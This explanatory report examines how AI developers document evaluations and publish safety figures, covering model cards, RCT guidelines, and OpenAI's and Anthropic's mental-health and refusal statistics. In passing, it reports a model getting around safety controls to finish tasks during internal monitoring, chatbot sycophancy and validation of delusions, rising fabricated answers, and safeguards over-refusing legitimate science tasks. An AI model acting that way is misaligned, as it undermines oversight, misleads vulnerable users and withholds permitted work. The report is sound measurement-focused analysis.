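Few AI developers publish records of their products in use that are as detailed as Waymo's crash counts. Developers also publish research papers and model documents, but the reporting tools for these were built around test scores. A buyer can usually learn from these publications how a model did on a benchmark, but seldom how it affected the people who used it.

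### Four reporting tools

A model card, also called a system card, is a document that a developer releases with a new model to give its basic details, test results and known risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe model cards as the most widely adopted format of this kind, but complain that developers often omit how they ran their tests. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model included results from a public test on laboratory procedures, which OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but the score is not comparable with other models' scores on the original version.

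NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects without review any paper that lacks a completed checklist. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about their claims, limitations and proofs, and about whether others can repeat the experiments and obtain the data and code. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* adds ethical rules, such as appropriate pay for human participants. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) points out that the checklist does not cover preregistration.

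*REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist for researchers in other sciences who use machine learning to reach their findings. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that leakage, an error in which information about the test answers gets into the training data, had affected hundreds of papers in dozens of fields, including a cancer study in Nature with more than 600 citations. Under REFORMS, researchers state their scientific claim and explain how the model supports it, follow good practice at each stage of building the model, and give enough detail for an independent researcher to verify the results. A hospital team could do all of this for a model that predicts blood poisoning without finding out whether nurses act on the predictions.

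McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, with advice from 23 experts, for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has six groups of criteria:

| Group | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns; which results would rule it in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | Number and type of questions; how graders worked and how far they agreed |
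| Model elicitation | Exact model version; active safety measures; how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusions; what would overturn them; forecasts; time for review before release; notable disagreements |

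Several of these would improve an impact claim, especially the exact model version and the results that would overturn the conclusion. But version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks, apart from some preliminary guidance in an appendix on human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Its human baseline is how well people score on the same questions as the model. This doesn't show how much better a novice would do with the model's help, which matters most for misuse.

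### Gaps in the records of test scores

These documents have large gaps even as records of test scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same test, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

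For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second figure to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences probably come from different test settings. Settings recorded as missing may appear in documents that the researchers' software did not collect. The researchers propose a record that software fills in automatically from public sources, with a warning where something is missing, but even a complete record would describe a test and not the model's real-world impact.

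### How weak baselines inflate results

Machine learning researchers call the comparator a "baseline", meaning the older method they compare a new one with. The choice of baseline matters because many papers claim to beat all earlier methods. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), often more than 30% of the papers at major AI conferences claim "state-of-the-art" performance in their abstracts.

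McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured the problem in research on solving the equations that describe how fluids move. Standard software solves these equations accurately but slowly, and researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. For a comparison to be fair, McGreivy and Hakim required that the neural network and the standard method be equally accurate or take equal time, and that the standard method be an efficient one for that equation.

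An invented example shows why accuracy matters when comparing speeds. A standard program takes 100 seconds to get within 0.01% of the right answer, but only 1 second to get within 1%. A neural network gets within 1% in half a second, so it is 200 times as fast as the program's more accurate run, but only twice as fast as the program at the same accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, published up to April 2023, that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that the network was better, and 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of the rules. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which did better than the network in seven. These are some of the changes:

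| Published result for the neural network | Result against a stronger standard method |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 40 to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simpler equations, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the whole field. McGreivy and Hakim also judged for themselves whether each comparison was fair, although they gave an article the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The articles they considered fair tended to claim smaller gains.

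McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of selective reporting. In a random sample of 60 papers on a related technique known to be slower than standard methods, 5 compared its speed with a standard method in the abstract, and 7 did so anywhere in the paper. Of the 76 articles that claimed a faster method, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence rather than proof, but it is hard to think of another reason for so large a gap.

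*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) covers models that learn from networks such as molecules. It found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed still gave at least one older method a lower score than another paper had already published for it. A paper with many comparisons counted even if only one was affected, and the share of individual results affected was at most 29.6% on any dataset. The rate was lower for a benchmark with a maintained public table of scores, where researchers can easily look up the best earlier result.

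*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, 2026) used a language model to build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from Nature, Science and Cell-family journals. The median baseline closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial prediction and the published deep learning model. For instance, if guessing scored 50% and the published model 90%, the baseline would score about 88%. In 12 studies, the baseline did at least as well as the published model. This check is cheap enough for a journal to run on every submission.

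Under NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, a paper on a real application should compare its new method with any non-AI methods that people commonly use for that application. The guidelines also create a category for negative results, but reviewers should accept only surprising ones that come with deeper analysis. A plain finding that a tool made no difference to its users would probably not qualify.

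### Higher standards for papers on deployments

Wilder and Zhou discuss papers about AI systems that charities, hospitals and governments use. They argue that conferences on AI for social good favour projects that both invent a new method and put it into use. Researchers may then steer a charity towards a problem that needs a new method when a simple existing tool would help it more. They may also "toss ML models over the fence" and count deployment as the achievement, whether or not it helped anyone.

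The recommendations depend on what the authors claim. Authors who ran a pilot can skip most of the demanding requirements if they call it a pilot and report only whether the system was workable and what went wrong. Authors who claim an effect from a randomised trial should register the trial and its analysis in advance, calculate the smallest effect the sample could detect, and explain how the outcome relates to people's welfare. For example, a health charity that measures how many messages people open should give evidence that opening them improves health.

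Many AI systems are used to choose who gets help. Suppose a clinic can phone 100 of its 1,000 patients each week and uses a model to pick them. A trial that randomly withholds calls from some of the chosen patients measures whether the calls work. To measure whether the model chooses better than the staff did, the clinic needs to compare these patients with other groups for whom staff still choose. Wilder and Zhou note that a partner organization with only one clinic can seldom run such a trial, though newer statistical methods can help under extra assumptions.

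When randomisation isn't possible, papers are expected at least to show the trend before the launch. Suppose the share of volunteers who accept a food charity's requests was 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% in the four months before a new system, and then 67% in each of the next four. The average rose from 63% to 67%, which looks like a gain of 4 points. But if the earlier trend had continued, the average would have reached 71%, so the system may have lowered the rate by 4 points. The trend might also have levelled off without the system, so a comparison group would still be better.

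Wilder and Zhou chose not to criticise individual papers and do not count how many deployment papers fall short, but the incentives they describe are easy to recognise. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, confirm that AI conferences do not require preregistration. NeurIPS hosted workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference.

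### Guidelines for randomised trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains the most detailed rules for measuring effects on people. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles:

- The outcome should measure what the researchers say it measures.
- The AI, and nothing else, should explain the difference between the groups.
- Researchers should state which people, tasks and systems the result applies to.
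- The statistics should support the conclusion.
- Others should be able to check the work.

CONSORT-AI already requires researchers to name the version of an AI system, but a company can update a model during a trial without telling anyone. If participants start at different times, some will have used a different version. The guidelines therefore tell researchers to fix the version for the whole trial where they can, record the prompts and settings, and check whether any change altered the results.

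Control groups pose a harder problem because anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose a tool saves 10 minutes on a report, 90% of the people with access use it, and 30% of the control group secretly use something similar. The groups will then differ by 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6 minutes on average. Under the guidelines, researchers track use with activity logs or screen recordings and report the 6 minutes as the main result. As a further check, they divide it by the difference in use (0.6), as in an encouragement trial, which recovers the 10 minutes. An employer whose staff already use chatbots on their own may care more about the 6-minute figure.

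Researchers should report each effect in its original units, such as minutes or errors, with a 95% confidence interval, and decide beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice. They should also be able to state the finding in one sentence that covers the people, tasks, AI, effect, comparator and period. METR's 2025 trial would meet this standard, but the British civil service's figure of 26 minutes a day would not, because it has no comparator. The sentence doesn't have to include the baseline, however, so researchers who ignored the guideline on units could still write "half the errors" without saying how many errors there were.

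The most contentious rule is the threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Most fields accept 0.05, so about 1 in 20 tools with no effect would pass. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines set the threshold at 0.005, or 1 in 200. Researchers still report results that miss it, but call them "suggestive" evidence. METR's 19% slowdown has a p-value of about 0.03, judging by its confidence interval, so it would be only suggestive.

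The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting a real effect. For example, a trial with two equal groups needs about 330 people in total instead of 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which the guidelines treat as a reasonable assumption. The larger sample seems reasonable to require of a vendor that wants to advertise a benefit, but it makes less sense in a study of whether a model helps people make weapons, where missing a real effect could be far worse than a false alarm.

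### What people who run the trials say

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials on language models, in fields including biosecurity, education and software. The median study had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations at the 0.005 threshold, roughly twice the effect size the guidelines suggest planning for. The interviewees disagreed less than one might expect about the main difficulties, and they knew of few easy solutions.

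One interviewee said that a model had begun refusing requests it had answered when the team designed the experiment, and that the team could no longer get the older version. Another expected control groups with internet access to cheat, since they could easily reach a chatbot. METR had a related problem when many developers in its study refused to work without AI. The interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, monitoring, separate schedules for the two groups, and letting participants admit to cheating without penalty after the study. They also wanted AI developers to keep a fixed version of a model available throughout a study.

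Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative effect, a problem one interviewee compared to a boiling frog. Suppose the first of five models raises novices' success rate on a dangerous task by 3 percentage points over no AI, and each later model adds another 3. No single release looks alarming, but the fifth model raises the rate 15 points above what it was with no AI. A developer can avoid this by also reporting each model's difference from a fixed reference point.

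Study results used in safety decisions are also easy to overgeneralize. A study measures how well people use a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know how well people will use it after years of practice. If a study finds no uplift for one way of making a weapon, the model might still help with another.

Model cards give so little detail that readers often cannot tell which limits apply. An interviewee asked about one such study, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were not expected to be published at all, because of security or commercial secrecy. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the account largely lacks the companies' own reasons for leaving out details.

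### A shared test site for AI in use

Most organisations cannot afford their own trials. Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that they share the work through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Large remote panels would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapted the tools, worked around them or gave up on them. FRAME would turn these accounts into regular indicators of how useful and troublesome each system is.

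Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence. Benchmarks show what a model can do in principle, local pilots and user studies show what happened in one setting, and long studies across many sites show who gains and who loses. They think decision-makers mostly lack this third kind of evidence, which is a fair description. FRAME's panels could reveal extra checking and rework that accuracy scores don't measure. But FRAME is still building its facilities, and panel members doing set tasks at home will not work under the time pressure of a hospital or the supervision of an office. To support an impact claim, FRAME would also need to compare the panels with similar people who do the same tasks without the AI.

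### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Small teams may be unable to meet these standards. The 33 guidelines include detailed usage logs, independent graders and samples large enough to compare subgroups, which would be difficult for a charity with two engineers. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges the burden and proposes templates, training and sample-size calculators to help. It rejects a shorter version on the grounds that the guidelines depend on one another. For example, registering a trial does little good if the team doesn't disclose all its outcomes. Wilder and Zhou's approach to pilots seems better for the smallest teams, because a team that cannot afford a trial can still publish useful findings as long as it doesn't claim an effect.

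Secrecy is a harder problem, because some details of a biological test could help an attacker and companies regard many of their prompts and model settings as trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. This is a sensible compromise for details that are dangerous to publish, but it suits commercial secrets less well, since a company could label anything awkward as sensitive. Keeping a prompt secret doesn't justify withholding the number of participants, the length of the study or the results in each group.

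Authors can also complete a checklist without improving their work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports a NeurIPS experiment in which authors volunteered 234 papers for a language model to compare with their checklist answers. Over 70% of those who answered a follow-up survey found the model useful, but volunteers are probably more conscientious than most authors. *Principles and Guidelines* states that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

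Asking only whether a paper includes a comparison achieves little. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on solving fluid equations, and all of them compared the new method with a standard one, so every author could truthfully have answered yes. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors explain in a separate paragraph how they chose the comparator and why it is fair, so that a reviewer who knows the field can disagree.

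## Safety figures that AI companies publish about their own products

Most safety figures in model cards are test scores, but companies sometimes also publish figures from live use. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model behind ChatGPT, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standard. More than 170 mental health clinicians had advised on the work.

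### How many people the percentages cover

OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of each of three problems in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
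| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one user can show signs of several problems. Readers also can't turn the weekly figures into yearly ones. The 1.2 million could be the same people all year or, at the other extreme, 62 million different people. By September 2026, more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, at least 700,000 people would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and at least 1.5 million would have shown signs of suicidal intent.

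These figures are not estimates of harm. Platformer cites a figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product this popular will have many users in distress, whether it helps them or not.

### What each reduction compares

OpenAI published six reductions, measured in two ways and against two different older models.

| Area | Reduction in live use, against the GPT-5 of 15 August | Reduction in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
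|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) |

None of the six comes with the rate before or after. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent got a response that fell short, a 65% cut would lower the weekly number from 120,000 to 42,000. If it was one in a thousand, the number would fall from 1,200 to 420. OpenAI counts any response that does "not fully comply" with its guidelines, which could presumably range from giving dangerous advice to leaving out a helpline.

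The live figures are before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and began to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the 65% for self-harm is the combined effect of all these changes. The kinds of conversation people had may also have changed between August and October. Testing both models on the same sample of conversations would have removed that problem.

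The clinicians' three samples total 1,814 responses, matching the more than 1,800 they reviewed, so each sample apparently includes responses from both the old and new models. If half of the 677 came from each model and clinicians disliked 40% of GPT-4o's responses, the 95% confidence interval around the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. If they instead disliked 10%, it would run from a 64% reduction to a 3% increase. Without GPT-4o's baseline rate, readers cannot tell whether the reduction could be due to chance.

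The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses. Random disagreement tends to shrink the measured difference between two models. For example, if the old model's true failure rate is 30% and the new one's is 10%, a reduction of 67%, clinicians who each mislabel 15% of responses at random would measure rates of 36% and 22%, a reduction of 39%. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. The clinicians' lower figures therefore don't necessarily contradict the 65% from live use, although the two also have different comparators.

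### Test scores from hard cases

OpenAI also tested both versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and scored the results with automated graders. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate scores for the same update, from tests of whether a response broke OpenAI's content rules.

| Test | August model | October model | Rise in score | Fall in failures |
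|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65 points | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 14 points | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 47 points | 94% |
| Addendum: self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 5.9 points | 47% |
| Addendum: self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 8.5 points | 44% |

The 65-point rise in the top row is unrelated to the 65% reduction in live use, though the two are easy to confuse. In the self-harm rows, the measured improvement depends on the test used, as the same update removed 61% of failures by one measure and 44% by another.

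OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses, so the August model's 73% failure rate on the first test does not show how often it fails in actual use. Suppose that only 1 in 100 sensitive conversations in actual use is as hard as the test, and that both models fail on 0.5% of the others. The August model would then fail in 1.2% of all sensitive conversations and the new model in 0.6%. That is a reduction of 53%, or about 0.65 percentage points, compared with 89% and 65 points on the test. OpenAI warns that its test error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* repeated the scores without the warning.

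The tests may also favour the new model because, according to the addendum, OpenAI based them on cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 95%. OpenAI's test was less extreme, since the August model still passed 27% of the time, but it probably contained more of the old model's weak points than the new one's, which nobody had yet found. OpenAI also used the same detailed guidelines to train the new model and to grade it, so some of the gain may come from learning what the graders look for.

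Hard tests are still useful for comparing models. If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one failure, which is far too few for a comparison. To tell whether a change helped, a developer needs cases where failures are common. But the score on those cases is misleading if it is quoted as the failure rate in ordinary use.

### False alarms when cases are rare

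Before OpenAI can measure anything in live use, it has to find the sensitive conversations among hundreds of millions of users, and its detector makes mistakes. At a prevalence of 0.07%, 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all 700 and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of everyone else would also flag about 1,000 users without those signs, so more than half of the users it flagged would be false positives.

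| | Per million users |
|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 700 |
| Other users wrongly flagged (0.1% of 999,300) | 999 |
| All users flagged | 1,699 |
| Share of flagged users who are real cases | 41% |

If 0.07% of users are affected and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces more false alarms than real cases. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would give 0.17% instead of 0.07%. An error rate of 0.1% per user is also harder to achieve than it sounds. If the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and a typical user sends 100 messages a week, it will flag about 0.1% of unaffected users each week.

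OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, which compares it with testing for a rare disease. To catch a useful share of the real cases, it says, it has to tolerate some false alarms. But it doesn't publish how many. If *s* is the share of real cases that the detector catches and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the published 0.07% is simply the share of users flagged, the true share depends on the detector's errors. If the detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, the true share is 0.025%, or 200,000 people. If it catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags no one, the true share is 0.14%, or 1.1 million people. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't state whether it did.

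A report on rare events therefore needs to give *s*, *f* and the share of flagged cases that are real, each with a confidence interval. It should also state whether the rates apply to messages or to users over a week, and who decided which cases were real. The share of flagged cases that are real is the easiest to estimate, because clinicians can read a sample of flagged cases. Estimating *s* is much harder. If the detector catches 80% of real cases, the missed cases are only 0.014% of users, and clinicians would have to read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users to find one or two.

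False alarms also distort the failure rate. In the table above, if ChatGPT responds badly to 10% of the 700 real cases and to none of the 999 false alarms, the measured failure rate is 4.1%. The relative reduction is still accurate if the detector doesn't change between measurements, which is a fair argument for publishing the ratio. But OpenAI expects its tools to change and warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable.

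### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has better test figures than OpenAI's report. Anthropic gives margins of error for most of its scores, and it ran earlier models again on the current tests. These are some of the shares of acceptable responses:

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
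|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, model without a system prompt | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 94.67% (± 0.73) |
| Harmful requests, on Claude.ai | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 58% (± 14) | 60% (± 14) |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm, on Claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |

In the top row, the failure rate rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, an increase of 2.3 percentage points, or 74% in relative terms. The rate hardly changed on Claude.ai, the consumer service, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the system prompt. It would therefore be accurate to report either that failures rose by 74% or that the consumer service was hardly affected. Anthropic calls the results "mixed".

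The tests of long conversations are much less precise. Their margin of error is 14 points, about what 47 independent conversations would give, so they cannot show whether the model got better or worse.

Comparing results across publications is riskier still. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had responded appropriately in 86% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. In September 2026, newer models scored 54% to 69%. Neither test used a system prompt. The scores may not be comparable, since Anthropic says it routinely updates its tests, and the September table doesn't include Opus 4.5. But some of the decline may be real, since Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 system card that newer models had regressed in such conversations. Including one older model in every table would let readers tell whether lower scores came from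 a harder test or a worse model.

The December post also includes a test on real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%. The models had to continue conversations that older models had often handled badly, so Anthropic cautions that the test doesn't measure how Claude behaves from the start of a chat. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the post reports that the newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, and its chart shows only relative scores.

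Anthropic also tests how often its models refuse malicious requests when working as coding agents. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The test used 61 prompts, each run ten times. If the 610 runs were independent, the margin of error for the 90.3% figure would be about 2 points. If runs of the same prompt nearly always end the same way, it would be about 7 points, and the gap between the models would be much less certain.

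The September card gives one safety rate from actual use, and it covers only Anthropic's internal use. Monitoring found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The card's summary doesn't give the number of responses monitored or an earlier model's rate. If Anthropic monitored ten million responses, there could have been almost 1,000 such cases.

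A rate also depends on whether testers measure the model alone or the whole product. In the September card's tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.59% on Claude.ai. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in outside evaluators' tests, the model refused about 35% of tasks on a test of long, complex work. Anthropic had run its own tests without the extra safeguards used in the released product, and those safeguards had mistaken science questions for dangerous biology or cybersecurity.

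### Counts without a total

Anthropic also publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the users who appeal and the bans it reverses. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) for 2024, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic for the two halves of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) for 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
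| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | | | |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts, so the share it banned may have risen or fallen. More people may have misused Claude, or Anthropic may have become better at catching them. The count may also include more kinds of bans than before. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans for breaking its usage policy, and by July 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

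Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is a minimum for the number of wrongful bans because most banned users never appealed. If wrongful bans were as common among those users as among the ones who appealed, there would have been about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Incident counts collected by journalists and researchers also give unreliable estimates of how often harm occurs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Dividing 50 by 800 million users gives one crisis per 16 million people, which is far too low because most crises never reach a newspaper. Each article may also prompt more families to come forward,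 so the count can rise while the true rate falls.

Comparisons between products are also unreliable. Suppose one chatbot has 800 million users and 40 reported crises, and another has 50 million users and 10. The second has four times as many reported crises per user, but journalists may have looked into it more closely. Even a complete count would include people who would have had a crisis without a chatbot. Incident reports are still valuable, because they show that a failure can happen and how.

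Outside testers can also show that a safeguard fails, but not how often. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas. In the same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that those safeguards had not warned parents. OpenAI could publish how many alerts it sent and estimate, from a reviewed sample, how many it should have sent.

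The table below compares the companies' figures with Waymo's crash data, which come closest to a complete record. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence estimates or failure rates.

| Figure | Denominator | Baseline | Interval | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reductions in live use | Not given | Older model named, rate not given | No | Not in the February 2026 update |
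| OpenAI, clinicians' ratings | 507 to 677 responses | Older model named, rate not given | No | Not in the February 2026 update |
| OpenAI, test scores | More than 1,000 conversations per area | Yes | No | Similar tests in later model cards |
| Anthropic, test scores | Share of test cases | Yes, with earlier models tested again | For most scores | Yes, but the tests change |
| Anthropic, monitoring of Mythos 5.1 | Completions, with no total in the summary | Not in the summary | Upper limit only | Not in the summary |
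| Anthropic, banned accounts | Not given | Earlier half-years | Not needed for a full count | Every six months |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 271.3 million miles | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Calls for regular reports, and reasons for caution

Platformer welcomed OpenAI's figures and hoped for updated ones within six months to a year. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, has also called for more disclosure. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his warning that AI companies prefer to publish findings that make them look good, such as signs that they have mental health harms under control. A regular publishing schedule, which some laws now require for certain safety reports, would help because a company that must publish every six months cannot wait for a good result.

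OpenAI's publications give Adler's point some support. The announcement led with the 65% to 80% figure. The addendum also reported that the new model scored lower on a test about extremism (92.5%, down from 93.3%) and made up answers more often on a factual test (52%, up from 49%), but few readers of the announcement will have seen those results.

OpenAI has kept publishing test scores, including results from mental health and emotional reliance tests in its system card for GPT-5.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement on such measures in a later model and objected that they only check whether a response broke OpenAI's policy, when he would rather know whether it helped the user. A response can follow every rule and still be useless to someone in a crisis, so even perfect compliance would be only a proxy for whether users benefit.

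Privacy is the companies' most serious reason for caution. OpenAI cites the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Publishing a total identifies nobody, but estimating how many cases a detector misses requires someone to read the private conversations of thousands of people, nearly all of whom are fine. Reviewers may also be in short supply, since the small team that reads ChatGPT messages cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Automated analysis can reduce the intrusion. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to study emotional conversations with Claude, and found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling chats.

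Companies can also reasonably say that the labels are too uncertain for precise figures. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and its own clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of responses. This uncertainty justifies wide intervals, but not publishing only once. When OpenAI changes its detector, it could run the old and new versions together for a month and publish both results so that readers can link the two series.

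The third worry is that people will use the information to get around the safeguards. Anthropic first kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users, because people can probe visible ones. It later apologised and made them visible. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that the safeguards would now be easier to work around and would need to raise more false alarms for a while. This risk is a good reason to keep detection rules and test prompts secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall error rates, since knowing that a detector misses 20% of cases doesn't reveal which cases it misses.

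Publishing such figures also carries a risk that companies avoid by staying silent. OpenAI's estimates led to headlines about millions of troubled users, although other popular chatbots probably have similar shares of such users. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, which a California court has combined into one proceeding, could also use a published failure rate as evidence. OpenAI hasn't given this risk as a reason for leaving out its baseline rates, but it would give any company a strong incentive to report only the improvement.

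## Checking the claims: advertising law, audits and access to data

A company that leaves out its baseline rates or failed pilots runs little risk unless someone else can look at the data. That may be a consumer protection agency, an auditor the company pays, or outsiders who obtain the raw records. They differ in when they look and what they can do about a claim the data don't support.

| | Who sees the data | When | What happens if the claim fails |
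|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising law | Government investigators | After the claim has reached customers | An order or settlement that restricts future claims |
| Paid audit | An auditor that the company chose | Usually once a year, or for one reporting period | A critical opinion, on which a regulator may act |
| Access to raw data | Journals, other researchers or, for medicines, a regulator such as the FDA | Before or after publication | A correction or withdrawal, or a refusal to approve the drug |

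### Advertising law and the 98% detector

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of more than 98% on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case in April 2025. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool could classify only academic writing accurately, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. In testing, it was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

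In the FTC announcement, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on how often the tool flagged human writing. Suppose a customer checks 1,000 texts, half of them written by AI, and the tool flags 53% of the AI texts, or 265. If it also flags 265 of the 500 human texts, it is right half the time. If it flags only 5 human texts, it is right 76% of the time, and 98% of its flags are correct. Workado's claim fails either way, but "98% accurate" could mean several things. A detector that misses nearly half of AI texts might still be useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid false accusations.

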